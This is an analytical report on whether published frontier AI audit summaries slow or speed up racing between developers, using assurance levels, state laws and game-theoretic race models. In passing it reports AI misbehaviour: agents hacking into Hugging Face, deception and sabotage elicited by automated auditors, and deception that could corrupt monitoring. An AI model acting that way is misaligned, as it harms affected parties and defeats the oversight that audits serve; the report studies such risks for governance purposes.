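# Whether public audit summaries reduce racing between frontier AI developers

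## What audit summaries are and what is meant by a race

Frontier AI developers are companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, that train general-purpose AI models that perform at or near the best current level. Outside organizations now examine some of these companies, sometimes with access to non-public systems and records, and publish part of what they find. When the examination is an audit, the published part is a public audit summary. It is usually shorter than the full report and leaves out confidential passages.

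People disagree about how such summaries affect competition between the companies. Testing takes time, and every company has a commercial reason to release its models early. Some argue that a company has less reason to hurry if it can see that its rivals test thoroughly. Others argue that rivals also learn from a summary how far ahead a company is, and that a rival that discovers it is behind may speed up. Both could be right, since one passage of a summary may reassure a reader and another may alarm them.

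### Audits, assessments and summaries

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines an audit more strictly than other kinds of outside checking. It uses "verification" to mean confirming whether a specific claim is true, for instance that a company used a stated amount of computing power to train a model. Evaluation means measuring or analyzing the properties of a model or of the organization that runs it. An assessment is any activity that involves either. An audit is a systematic examination in which a qualified party checks an organization's activities, records, technologies and claims, to assure others that its statements are accurate or that it meets a standard. A frontier AI audit must also be done by a third party with deep access to non-public information.

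By these definitions, a university group that tests a public chatbot with a set of questions has made an assessment. A team that reads a company's internal risk documents, interviews its staff and checks whether managers followed their own release rules is much closer to doing an audit. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to examine the whole company, because a sound verdict on one product can mislead. For example, auditors might establish that a flagship chatbot is well controlled but never look at an internal model with far broader permissions.

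The paper has nearly fifty authors, and some of them work for organizations that carry out such assessments, including METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. They are partly arguing for their own new profession, but their definitions are still usable. They acknowledge that, as of December 2025, frontier AI auditing as they define it did not yet exist and public reporting of outside assessments was sparse. Companies sometimes did not even name the evaluators they had used.

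Under the proposal, the public would see a small part of what the auditors write. The full report would set out the scope of the work, any exclusions, the level of assurance, the conclusions with any reservations, the reasoning behind them, and recommended fixes. The company's board and relevant executives would receive the full report, as would regulators in some cases. Other employees and relevant government bodies could get a lightly redacted version. Everyone else would get a standardized summary of the scope, assurance level and conclusions. The company could publish this summary with a statement from the auditor that it is fair, and an arbitrator would settle disputes over what to cut.

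The developer has usually had a chance to act before a summary is published. Auditors show it draft findings so that it can correct factual errors, and it may also fix faults before publication. A clean summary can therefore follow an audit that found many problems. A summary can also go out of date quickly, because the developer can change a filter, a tool or a model within days of the auditors' last test. For this reason, Brundage and colleagues want every conclusion to state the conditions under which it holds and to lapse when those conditions are no longer met.

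### How much an audit can establish

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) for audits. Each level describes how sure the auditors are of their conclusions. The levels do not grade the company, so auditors could in principle conclude, with high assurance, that a company's safeguards are very poor.

| Level | Length of the work | What auditors can examine | What they still cannot rule out | Readiness, as forecast in January 2026 |
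|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | One system, through its programming interface, and some internal documents | Gaps between documents and practice; any deliberate concealment | Achievable now, with early pilots complete |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Several systems in more depth, samples of training logs, decision records, staff from several departments | Problems in places they did not sample; hidden training runs; sophisticated fraud | Early to mid-2026, with investment |
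| AAL-3, high | Several years | All models, and major decisions as managers make them | Deception that corrupts the monitoring itself; compromised hardware suppliers | Uncertain, possibly early 2027 |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | All of this, plus tamper-evident logs, hardware checks and unannounced inspections | Evasion techniques that the designers of the checks have never met | Uncertain, possibly late 2027 |

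Only AAL-1 was in use when the paper appeared. The paper lists METR's review of an Anthropic report on the risk of sabotage by its models among the first examples. It concedes that AAL-1 work would not count as an audit under some standards in other fields, since the auditors take most of what the company tells them at face value. It recommends AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI in general and AAL-2 as the near-term goal for the most advanced developers. Its cost estimates, which it calls very uncertain, are $300,000 to $600,000 for an AAL-1 engagement, $1 million or more for AAL-2, and several million dollars a year for the two highest levels.

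These levels matter for racing because a rival company needs more assurance than a customer does. A customer may be content to know that competent outsiders found no glaring faults. A rival deciding whether it can safely slow down also needs to know whether the audited company could have fooled its auditors. At AAL-1 and AAL-2, the auditors assume that it did not try. The authors say that even an AAL-3 audit would not satisfy a very skeptical party when the stakes are very high. They designed AAL-4 with arms control in mind, and mention checks on a possible agreement between the United States and China as one use for it. So the summaries that companies can produce today are weakest on the question a suspicious competitor would care about most, which is whether the audited company deceived its auditors.

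### What is voluntary and what the law requires

In the United States, the federal government relies on pledges. On September 29, 2026, President Trump and leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which now owns the AI developer xAI, signed a voluntary accord. *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* (Duball) gives its formal name as the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. Trump told reporters, "They're going to be policing each other," according to *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards* (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026). The companies promised internal controls and an independent external auditor to judge whether the controls work. They also promised that a committee of each company's board would evaluate the auditors' reports, according to *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police'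 AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026). The signers acknowledged that it might make sense to turn these steps into law over time.

The accord at first had no dates, but on December 3 the White House published a timetable, which Stan (2026) set out in full in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. Each company is to hire its external auditor by December 31, 2026. By January 31, 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for its safety controls in place and aim to hold the first meeting of the board committee. The timetable sets no deadline for the auditors to finish and does not commit any company to publish what its auditor finds. Companies would need to see each other's audit findings to police each other, but so far the accord promises reports only to each company's own directors.

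State law goes further. California's SB 53, enacted in September 2025 and later a model for the New York and Illinois laws, covers frontier models, defined as those trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Its heaviest duties fall on frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million. The statute, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), requires these large developers to publish a framework explaining how they assess and limit catastrophic risk, including how they use third parties. With each new frontier model, they must also publish summaries of their risk assessments, the results, and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. They may redact trade secrets and security details. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of the risks from models in internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule,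 but the public has no right to see these.

All of these are the company's own summaries, and SB 53 requires no audit. According to a California State Assembly committee analysis, an earlier draft would have required yearly third-party audits starting in 2030, a delay meant to let the auditing industry grow. In September 2026 the state enacted laws that, according to StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026), create a framework for independent verification organizations and a state registry of AI auditors.

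New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. It will require large developers to publish and follow a risk framework and to report safety incidents, according to the law firm Davis Polk. In March 2026, the governor signed amendments that brought the act into line with California's. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) notes that the amendments also give the state's financial regulator broad power to make further rules.

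Illinois is the exception. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway et al., 2026) describes a July 2026 act that requires large frontier developers to hire an independent third party to audit their compliance every year, starting in 2028. Within 30 days of receiving the auditor's report, the developer must publish a redacted copy with a summary and send the report to two state offices. A developer that skips the audit or fails to publish risks a civil penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for any later one. The first summaries under this law will appear in 2028 at the earliest.

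An Illinois auditor will judge whether a developer has complied with the act and whether its internal controls for compliance work. Brundage and colleagues point out that existing rules contain few substantive safety standards and mostly require companies to have policies of some kind, so a developer could pass by faithfully following a modest framework. In their comparison, the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI deals fully with deliberate misuse, unintended model behavior and information security, and partly with social harms such as emotional dependence on chatbots. The California and New York laws deal fully only with information security.

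### The race

In this report, race dynamics arise when each developer cuts testing or safety work because it fears that a rival will get ahead. Suppose two hypothetical companies, A and B, are about to release similar models into a market worth 10 units of profit. If they release together, they take 5 each. If one cuts its testing and releases first, it takes 8 and leaves 2 for the other. But a poorly tested model may cause an accident that damages trust in the whole industry, so each company that cuts testing reduces expected profit by 2 units for both A and B.

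| | B tests fully | B cuts testing |
|---|---|---|
| **A tests fully** | A gets 5, B gets 5 | A gets 0, B gets 6 |
| **A cuts testing** | A gets 6, B gets 0 | A gets 1, B gets 1 |

If B tests fully, A earns 5 by testing and 6 by cutting. If B cuts, A earns nothing by testing and 1 by cutting. A therefore earns more by cutting whatever B does, and the same is true for B. So both cut and each earns 1, when each could have earned 5 if both had tested fully. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. It can happen even if neither company is reckless or misjudges the danger.

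Cutting testing is the better choice in this example because being first gains a company 3 units (8 instead of 5), while its own carelessness loses it only 2. If carelessness lost it more than 3, because customers left a company with an unsafe product or a court made it pay, full testing would be the better choice whatever the rival did. The same would be true if thorough testing became so quick that a company lost little of its lead by doing it.

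Knowing for certain that B tests fully does not by itself solve the dilemma, because A still earns 6 by cutting and 5 by testing. If published findings reduce racing, as their advocates believe, they must do so by changing the payoffs or by letting each company make its own restraint depend on the other's over repeated releases.

Brundage and colleagues think real developers face the same pressure as A and B. Developers pursue capability, speed and market position while also deciding when their own systems are too risky to release, and they describe pressure inside companies on safety teams to narrow the scope of their work or sign off early to meet a launch date. Brundage and colleagues also cite the Boeing 737 MAX, where commercial pressure overrode safety concerns under a regime that let the manufacturer do much of its own certification. This is good evidence that competition gives developers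 a motive to cut testing short, and that the motive can act through pressure on safety teams. But we can't tell from it how many days of testing competition removes, or whether a company with no rivals would have tested for longer.

In *AI Has Been A Race to the Bottom, Towards Alignment* (2026), Will Rinehart, writing for the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank in Washington, grants that competition has produced a race but argues that the race has been towards alignment, meaning models that behave as their developers intend. In Rinehart's view, the pressure to release new models has also given companies strong reasons to build better tools for finding and fixing bad behavior. The main example is Petri, an automated auditor. One model puts a target model through long, realistic scenarios to elicit behavior such as deception, sabotage and flattery, and another model scores the exchange.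 The scores give developers a measure they can work to improve. Scores for misaligned behavior fell substantially over 2025 at Anthropic, and Google and OpenAI also made significant progress.

In the terms of the example, Rinehart is proposing that misbehaving models harm their makers more than pessimists assume, and that automation has made testing cheaper. Either would weaken the dilemma, and the second is hard to dispute. But the falling scores do not show that competition caused the fall, since safety research might have advanced as fast or faster if companies had been in less of a hurry. Rinehart also calls xAI "a different story altogether", though it competes in the same market, so competition is evidently not enough to make models behave better. A developer that trains against a test can also improve its score by more than it improves its model, a risk that Brundage and colleagues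 raise about audit standards generally. Models could become better behaved even as testing periods get shorter. Rinehart does not claim the matter is settled, and allows that the trend may fail once models become much more capable.

### Safety information and capability information

A rival can learn two kinds of information from a published summary. Safety information is about how carefully a developer tests and safeguards its models, such as whether managers followed the release rules, how many weeks the testers had, and whether the safeguards held under attack. Capability information is about how advanced the developer's models or methods are. In the example, safety information helps A judge which column B has chosen, and capability information helps it estimate the prize for being first. The split of 8 to 2 assumes that the companies are level. If A discovered that B was a year behind,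 A could test for months and still be first, but if A discovered that B was about to release something better, the same delay would look very damaging.

Safety information and capability information are hard to separate in an audit summary. Brundage and colleagues give a sample conclusion for each assurance level, and some would reveal more to competitors than others. In the AAL-2 sample, the auditors confirm that the company followed its release procedure for a particular model. This is almost entirely safety information, and a competitor would learn almost nothing from it about the model's capabilities. In the AAL-1 sample, the auditors report that three weeks of testing found no evidence that the system can reliably help with novel cyberattacks. This is reassuring about safety, but a competitor would also learn roughly where the model's capabilities end. If the auditors had found such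 evidence, a public warning would also have told competitors that a model with this capability exists. In the AAL-3 sample, the auditors certify that no undisclosed training run exceeded an agreed size, from which competitors can infer an upper limit on what the company could have been building in secret.

Dangerous-capability tests are the awkward case because auditors measure capability for the sake of safety. The risk assessment summaries that California requires with each new model raise the same difficulty, though by then the model is on sale and rivals can test it themselves. Findings about unreleased models are more sensitive because a competitor may have no other way to learn what those models can do.

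## How publishing audit results could slow a race or speed it up

Public audit summaries could slow a race between developers in at least four ways and speed it up in at least four others. Most of the arguments that they would slow a race have a counterpart that starts from the same fact and reaches the opposite conclusion. For example, news about a rival's models may reassure one company but push another to move faster, and a good audit result rewards careful testing but also brings in money for faster development.

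### Fear of rivals, and progress worth chasing

Brundage and colleagues argue in an appendix that verified information can calm an arms race between countries. Neither of two competing countries can see how advanced the other's AI is or how carefully its developers work, so each assumes the worst and feels pressure to cut corners on safety. Neither government is likely to let the other inspect its developers, but independent auditors whom both trust could inspect them instead and confirm that both sides keep to shared safety commitments. Each side would then have less reason to take risks.

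In *The Launch of AVERI*, Brundage applies much the same idea to companies. The post announces a nonprofit he cofounded to promote frontier AI audits, and argues that competitors need to trust each other to follow common standards so that nobody gets ahead by cutting corners. The argument holds for companies only in part, because auditors need a shared commitment to check developers against, and developers still mostly follow safety frameworks they each wrote for themselves.

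It also matters what a company would do if it were certain that its rival tested fully. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019) give a rule for this in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*. Let p be company A's estimate of the probability that company B will test fully. A should test fully if, given p, testing earns more on average than cutting. With the payoffs in the earlier example, testing earns A an average of 5p units, and cutting earns 6p + (1 − p), or 5p + 1. Cutting earns 1 unit more whatever p is, even if A is certain that B will test fully.

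Now suppose that courts would find a company negligent if it tested less than its rival, with expected damages of 2 units. A would then earn only 4 by cutting tests while B tests fully, and its average payoff from cutting would fall to 3p + 1. Testing is the better choice whenever p is above one half. If A had put p at 40 percent, and a credible summary of B's audit raised it to 80 percent, A would switch from cutting to testing. So reassurance can work, but only if something else, such as liability, already penalizes a company for testing less than its rival. A must also have been too pessimistic about B, because if B was skimping on tests, an honest summary would lower p.

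The same appendix blames arms races partly on a lack of verified information about competitors' capabilities, but publishing such information can easily speed up a race. If a summary mentions a test result that a rival did not expect, the rival's managers may conclude that they are further behind than they thought, or that a line of research they had neglected works, and bring forward their own research or release. If they have no spare staff or computing power, they have to cut testing time to do so. Askell and colleagues think that a close contest makes restraint harder because each leader gains more by abandoning it. They also cite work on research races in which, under some conditions, companies that are behind invest to catch up.

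Even an audit's title can reveal something to competitors. In 2026 METR published an *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. From the title alone, a competitor would have learned that outsiders thought there was an acceleration worth measuring.

An audit summary can prompt rivals to pursue a capability only if it tells them something new, which it rarely does once the model is on sale. Knowing that something is possible is also very different from knowing how to do it. Alarming news can also push people towards restraint. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) links growing calls for government intervention to a series of disclosures by AI companies. In one of these, in April 2026, Anthropic announced that an unreleased model had found and exploited security flaws that had gone unnoticed for nearly two decades.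 These disclosures were company announcements, not audit summaries, and calling for a slowdown is much easier than carrying one out. Still, the response to them is a reason to doubt that information about capabilities always makes rivals speed up.

Withholding audit results doesn't keep rivals calm either. As Askell and colleagues point out, companies can react to what they expect of their competitors without knowing anything for certain. The effect of a summary therefore depends on what rivals already believed. It will calm them if they thought a competitor was more advanced or more reckless than it is, but it will push them to move faster if they had underestimated its progress.

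### Rewards for care, and more money for development

Customers would read audit summaries too, which could change what a company earns by testing. Brundage and colleagues worry about adverse selection. Responsible developers spend more on safety, while careless ones can make similar claims for less. Buyers who can't tell them apart end up favoring the careless ones.

Suppose careful testing costs a developer 1 unit, and buyers would pay 2 units more for a model they knew was well tested. If half of all developers test carefully but buyers cannot tell which, they will pay every developer about 1 unit extra. The careful developer spends that unit on testing, while the careless one keeps it. If buyers can rely on audits, they will pay the full 2 units extra to the careful developer and nothing extra to the careless one. The careful developer is then 1 unit ahead, less the cost of the audit.

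Brundage and colleagues expect businesses and government agencies that lack the expertise to evaluate models to rely on a shared assessment instead. Insurers, some of which now exclude AI-related harms altogether, would get the data they need to set prices, and could offer better terms to businesses that build on audited models. Cheaper insurance would lower a developer's cost of capital. The paper compares this with early insurance against cyberattacks, a market that struggled until standardized security assessments gave insurers enough data. The AI Underwriting Company, which has proposed an underwriting standard based partly on audits, employs two of the paper's authors and helps fund AVERI, so some of the people making this argument may profit if it proves right.

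The weakest step in this mechanism is buyer demand, because buyers pay for safety that protects them. A hospital will pay more for a model that does not invent drug doses, but it has much less reason to pay for one that refuses to help a stranger attack a power grid. Askell and colleagues illustrate harm to outsiders with a 2018 recall of more than 8,000 Volkswagen vehicles for a possible brake fault, which endangered pedestrians as well as buyers. Companies tend to spend too little on preventing such harm unless somebody makes them pay for the harm. Courts and insurers can do that, but only up to what a company is able to pay, and a catastrophe could cost far more. So this mechanism should work best for everyday reliability and privacy, and worst for the catastrophic risks that make people worry about a race.

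The effect of publishing audit results also depends on how many companies take part. Brundage and colleagues concede that audits will always cost something, and that if only some developers accept them, the responsible ones may be at a disadvantage while the public remains exposed to risks from the rest. This is in tension with their claim that developers who pass rigorous audits gain a competitive advantage. Both can be true, depending on whether buyers pay enough extra to outweigh the burden of the audit. For a large developer, the auditors' fee is probably a smaller part of that burden than the time of senior safety staff or the risk of revealing something to a competitor that publishes nothing in return. An accident at an unaudited company could also hurt the audited ones. The paper's example is Three Mile Island, the American nuclear accident that set back a whole industry.

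If buyers and investors do respond to audits, audits may also speed up a race by enlarging the market that companies compete for. Brundage and colleagues count wider adoption and more confident investment among the main benefits of auditing. They mention that leaders of the young aviation industry supported the Air Commerce Act of 1926 because they thought airplanes could not reach their commercial potential without federal safety standards. Suppose that clean audits double the market in the earlier example from 10 units to 20, and that the first company to release still takes four fifths of it. The advantage of releasing first, compared with releasing together, then rises from 3 units to 6. If carelessness still costs a company only 2 units, its net gain from cutting tests rises from 1 unit to 4. Carelessness would have to cost more than 6 units to remove the incentive to cut tests.

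This chain works only if a lack of assurance is limiting investment, which looks doubtful for the largest developers. Axios calls building AI infrastructure the most expensive bet of its kind in history and puts the share of the stock market tied to AI at roughly 40 percent. Investors committed that money when frontier audits barely existed. Clean summaries may matter more in health care, defense and other fields where buyers demand outside assurance. Extra investment need not reduce testing, since a richer company can hire more testers, but it does give the company more to lose by being late.

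### Learning from published methods, and reports written in a hurry

*Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) argues that AI developers learn from each other how to test more thoroughly, mainly through what they publish. Cotra, who has worked on METR's investigations, often talks to researchers at AI companies who read rivals' papers and risk reports to see how those rivals train models to behave well or monitor them in use. If a report gave enough detail, another company could try the method on its own systems and see whether it works. Over time, developers could arrive at common technical standards, which Cotra wants somebody to enforce across the industry and internationally. Copying a proven method takes less time than inventing one, so a company that tests carefully loses less of its lead. Uniform standards would then prevent any company from gaining an advantage by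 skipping careful testing.

Companies copy each other's public safety policies. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* dates the first such policy to September 2023 and counts policies from twelve companies since then. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said at a Council on Foreign Relations event that other companies had followed Anthropic's policy within months. His account credits his own company with the trend, however, and a policy document is far easier to copy than a monitoring system.

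Cotra says that sharing detailed information privately with competitors is very hard, both socially and legally, and that people who have tried it found it very difficult in practice. Publishing avoids much of that difficulty. How much the law stands in the way of private sharing is open to dispute. Miller, a lawyer, writes in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that companies already have more room for joint safety work than the antitrust waiver debate implies. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) treats it as an open question whether safety cooperation among competitors fits within existing antitrust law or needs clearer guidance from regulators. If Miller is right, the law leaves room for companies to exchange safety methods privately, though a cautious company lawyer may still advise against it.

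Published reports rarely give enough detail. Cotra admits that current reports don't go deep enough to be as useful as they could be. Companies' claims about the risk of losing control of AI are also too general for anyone to verify or disprove cleanly, and no company's public claims cover all the important questions. An earlier critique, *AI companies’ eval reports mostly don’t support their claims*, makes a similar complaint about tests for dangerous capabilities at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The companies published strong-looking results but usually did not explain why those results meant the models were safe.

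Any argument that relies on verification has a problem when the claims being verified are vague. If an auditor confirmed, for example, that a company "takes monitoring seriously", a rival would learn almost nothing. Brundage and colleagues therefore want auditors to judge companies against outside standards as well as their own claims. Cotra replies, in effect, that there are no adequate standards yet for loss of control, because nobody has a good shared picture of the present risk or of what companies do about it. On this view, it is too early to talk about auditing, and outside investigators should first produce much more evidence and publish as much of it as they can. In practice, there are limits to what gets published. METR's report on the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents hacked into the company Hugging Face included an appendix on methods, but METR did not share its prompts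 or code. The details that would let a rival copy a safety method may also reveal how a company's models work, which is capability information.

Cotra also expects publication to help by letting scientists outside the companies join the argument over standards. These scientists would suffer from a catastrophe like anyone else but have much less to gain from speed than company employees do, so they would probably push for slower and safer standards.

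Detailed reports take time to write, and a deadline can ruin them. Greenblatt, in *Attaching requirements to model releases has…*, objects to requiring companies to publish safety information before they can release a model. Releases are already complicated and usually rushed, so managers will press staff to finish the report on time regardless of quality, and safety researchers will spend hours on it that they could have spent better elsewhere. Greenblatt also thinks that most of the risk probably comes from models that companies use internally, often before any release. A rule tied to release misses those models and may encourage the belief that a model is harmless until it is released.

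Strictly, this is an argument that release deadlines make safety work worse, which could happen without the race speeding up. A report that a company must finish before release could even delay the release, but it would do so reliably only if somebody could reject a poor report, since the company could otherwise hand one in. Greenblatt offers a judgment about how companies behave, without counting rushed reports. One episode is at least consistent with that judgment. Greenblatt (2025) pointed out in *Ryan Greenblatt's Quick takes* that in May 2025 Anthropic relaxed one of the security requirements in its own policy about a week before announcing that it had put that level of protection in place. The requirement no longer covered theft by employees with access to systems that handle the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Anthropic called the change minor.

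Greenblatt would prefer reports every quarter, or within a month or so of a release. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) already covers a fixed period instead of a particular model. The drawback is that a company may use a new model for weeks before anyone reports on it. Greenblatt accepts this as long as progress is gradual and companies keep a margin of safety, ideally with safeguards strong enough for any model they might train in the next six months. If progress sped up a lot, reports would have to come more often. Illinois will require yearly audits, which looks slow by this measure. California ties its public summaries to new models, which encourages the rush that Greenblatt describes.

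### Promises to slow down, and bad examples

The idea that companies could restrain themselves on condition that others do, and show each other that they have, goes back at least to a 2019 paper by Askell and two colleagues at OpenAI. They defined cooperation as each company keeping up an acceptable level of safety work and expecting the others to do the same, while they all still compete in research. Trust grows in steps. When one company shows that it is keeping to a safety norm, a second company thinks it more likely that others will match its own restraint, so it keeps to the norm too and lets the first company see that it does. They recommend opening up gradually, so that neither side has much to gain by cheating at any one stage.

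Developers have more reason to keep such a promise when they compete repeatedly. Suppose that the original payoffs apply, without the damages, and that A and B expect to compete over many releases. Each promises to test fully for as long as the other does. If A breaks its promise, it earns 6 units per release instead of 5 until B finds out, and 1 per release from then on. If B finds out before the next release, A does better to keep its promise as long as it values each release at least a fifth as much as the one before. If A could cheat on four releases before B noticed, that threshold would rise to about two thirds. Late or infrequent audit summaries therefore make promises easier to break. If A believes that a single release could settle the race for good, later releases matter little to it, and so it has little reason to keep its promise. Askell and colleagues also warned that very rapid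 progress would make the contest more like a game played once.

AI developers' promises to hold back have been hard to check. In 2018 OpenAI said that it would "stop competing with and start assisting" a "value-aligned", safety-conscious project that came close to building artificial general intelligence (AI with broadly human-level abilities) before OpenAI did. It is hard to see how an auditor could have certified that a project was value-aligned. In June 2026 Anthropic's research institute said it expected Anthropic to slow down or pause if other developers near the frontier verifiably did so too, in a passage quoted in Constellation Research's *My internal monologue reading Anthropic's big idea posts*. This offer was easier to check, but it depended on verification systems that did not yet exist. Anthropic also thought that a meaningful slowdown would need several well-resourced developers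 in several countries to agree, according to the Council on Foreign Relations. That same week OpenAI argued that democratic governments, not companies acting alone, must set the rules, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported.

In July more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a statement asking the US government to help build the tools for a slowdown, according to Fortune (2026). Axios reported that signers acknowledged no company could risk slowing down alone. By September Amodei was calling outright for slower gains in capability in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). But companies can evidently slow down to some extent on their own. Cotra notes that both OpenAI and Anthropic reported slowing some of their training to improve safety after a run of incidents in which models misbehaved. Neither company waited for an auditor to confirm that anyone else had slowed.

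The weakest step in the chain is the auditor's confirmation that a rival has kept its promise. A summary of how a company tested one model provides little information about how fast it is training the next. To confirm a slowdown, auditors would have to rule out hidden training runs, which they cannot do at the two lower assurance levels. Askell and colleagues add that companies may disagree in good faith about what they agreed to, which leaves no clear line between keeping a promise and breaking it. This mechanism also does not strictly need a public summary, because an auditor could tell the other companies in confidence whether the promise was kept. Publication mainly adds outside pressure, since customers, employees and governments would also learn of a breach.

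Conditional promises carry more legal risk than shared safety methods because an agreement to slow down restricts what competitors sell. Scripps News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (2026) reports that the plaintiffs accuse the companies of coordinating to slow AI development, possibly at the expense of paying subscribers. AI companies have asked Congress and federal regulators for an antitrust exemption to coordinate a slowdown. The Trump administration calls the request "moat-digging", according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*.

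Companies that match each other's restraint may also match each other's carelessness. Askell and colleagues describe one company cutting its safety work to move faster, which worsens its rivals' prospects and gives them a reason to cut theirs. A published report could start this process by revealing, for example, that a respected developer tested for five days while others took a month. Safety staff at the other companies would then find it harder to defend a month of testing. Distrust reinforces itself, as trust does, so Askell and colleagues see some value in forgiveness, which keeps one lapse or misunderstanding from ending all cooperation.

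When an audit report shows that a company has been careless, whether rivals copy it depends largely on the consequences. The report is a warning to them if the company loses customers or pays a fine, but if nothing happens, it suggests that they could do the same without penalty. Such reports may be rare while audits are voluntary, because companies can correct faults before publication, negotiate over the text or decline an audit. Competitors would more often see no report and have to guess why. From 2028, the Illinois law will make it harder for companies to publish nothing, even after an unfavorable audit.

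### What to look for

Several of these effects could operate at once, and they can be hard to tell apart. A company that releases a model early after reading a rival's summary may be chasing the rival's progress, copying its short tests, or keeping to a date it had already planned. The summary's content helps distinguish these explanations, since only capability information should prompt chasing and only safety information should prompt copying. Any release plans the company announced beforehand also help.

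| Proposed effect | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Reassurance | A company tests for longer after a rival's clean summary, above all if it had thought the rival careless | Testing periods stay the same however good rivals' summaries are |
| Rewards for care | Contracts and insurance prices favor developers with good audits, and developers test more to earn them | Buyers and insurers ignore audits |
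| Shared methods | A safety method from one developer's summary turns up at another within months | Developers copy the wording of policies but not the methods |
| Conditional promises | Developers name what they would slow and on what evidence, then slow down when auditors confirm that others have | Promises stay general, or nobody slows down after confirmation |
| Pursuit | A rival moves up a project soon after a summary reveals progress it could not have known about | Rivals change their plans only after product launches |
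| Faster adoption | Orders and funding rise after a clean result, and testing shrinks as the stakes grow | Money follows model performance whatever auditors find |
| Bad examples | Rivals loosen their own rules after a report shows a developer testing less | Rivals tighten their rules after seeing the developer pay for it |
| Rushed reports | Reports due at release are thinner or contain more errors than reports due on fixed dates | Reports are equally good on either schedule |

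## What race models say about knowing a rival's progress and safety work

Economists and AI researchers have modeled races between developers who can trade safety for speed. In some models, developers take more risks when they know each other's progress, while in others this knowledge is what allows them to hold back. The models disagree mostly because they make different assumptions about how surely the more advanced developer wins and whether its rivals can respond to what they learn. Fewer models deal with information about rivals' safety work, and in those the most important variable is the probability that somebody notices when a developer skips that work.

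### A race that the most capable team always wins

*Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models n teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and μ and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. Only the winner's safety level then affects the outcome, because the winner's AI works as intended with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

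A team gets a payoff of 1 if its own AI succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival succeeds, where e is the enmity between teams. At e = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad for it as a disaster. When μ is small, the teams have similar capabilities, so almost any of them can get ahead by dropping its precautions, but when μ is large the gaps are usually too wide for that.

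Armstrong and colleagues solve the model for three states of knowledge. In each, they look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices where no team could gain by changing only its own. In the table, K means en − e + 1.

| Whose capability the teams know | Winner's safety level | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's, not even their own | μ/(en), or 1 if μ ≥ en | 1 − μ/(en), or 0 if μ ≥ en |
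| Only their own | x/K, where x is the winner's capability, or 1 if x ≥ K | 1 − nμ/((n + 1)K) if μ < K; otherwise K^n/((n + 1)μ^n) |
| Everyone's | Δ/e, where Δ is the winner's lead over the second team, or 1 if Δ ≥ e | 1 − μ/(e(n + 1)) if μ < e; otherwise 1 − μ/(e(n + 1)) + (μ − e)^(n+1)/(e(n + 1)μ^n) |

The first row comes from comparing the gain and loss from a small cut in safety, ε. The cut raises a team's chance of winning by ε/μ, and winning instead of losing is worth es. But the team would have won one race in n anyway, and in those races the cut adds a risk of ε, which lowers the team's average payoff by ε/n. The gain and loss are equal when s = μ/(en).

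The last row depends on what the second-best team can do. To overtake a leader with safety level s, it must set its own safety level below s by more than the gap Δ. Overtaking therefore earns it at most s − Δ, while losing earns it (1 − e)s. It stops trying to overtake when losing is at least as good, which happens when s is no higher than Δ/e. The highest safety level the leader can choose without being overtaken is therefore Δ/e.

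In an example with e = 1 and μ = 2, team A has a capability of 1.3 and team B has 1.0. If neither team knows either capability, both choose complete safety and A wins without risk. If each knows only its own capability, A chooses a safety level of 0.65 and B chooses 0.5. A still wins, but with a 35 percent chance of disaster. If both teams know both capabilities, A's lead of 0.3 allows it a safety level of only 0.3, and the chance of disaster rises to 70 percent. When the gap is wide, knowing the rival's capability lowers the risk. If A has 1.9 and B has 0.4, the chance of disaster is 5 percent when each team knows only its own capability and zero when both know both.

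So a leader that knows it is far ahead can relax, while one that knows its lead is narrow has to cut safety work. Across all possible pairs, the cutting outweighs the relaxing in this case, as the first row below shows. The other rows use different numbers.

| Teams | Enmity | μ | Nobody's capability known | Own capability known | Everyone's capability known |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
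| 5 | 1 | 10 | 0% | 0.5% | 22% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |

The five-team row shows most clearly why public knowledge can be so much worse. When teams know only their own capability, the winner takes big risks only if its capability is low, which requires all five teams to have drawn low capabilities. When teams also know each other's capabilities, the winner takes big risks whenever the top two are close, which happens far more often.

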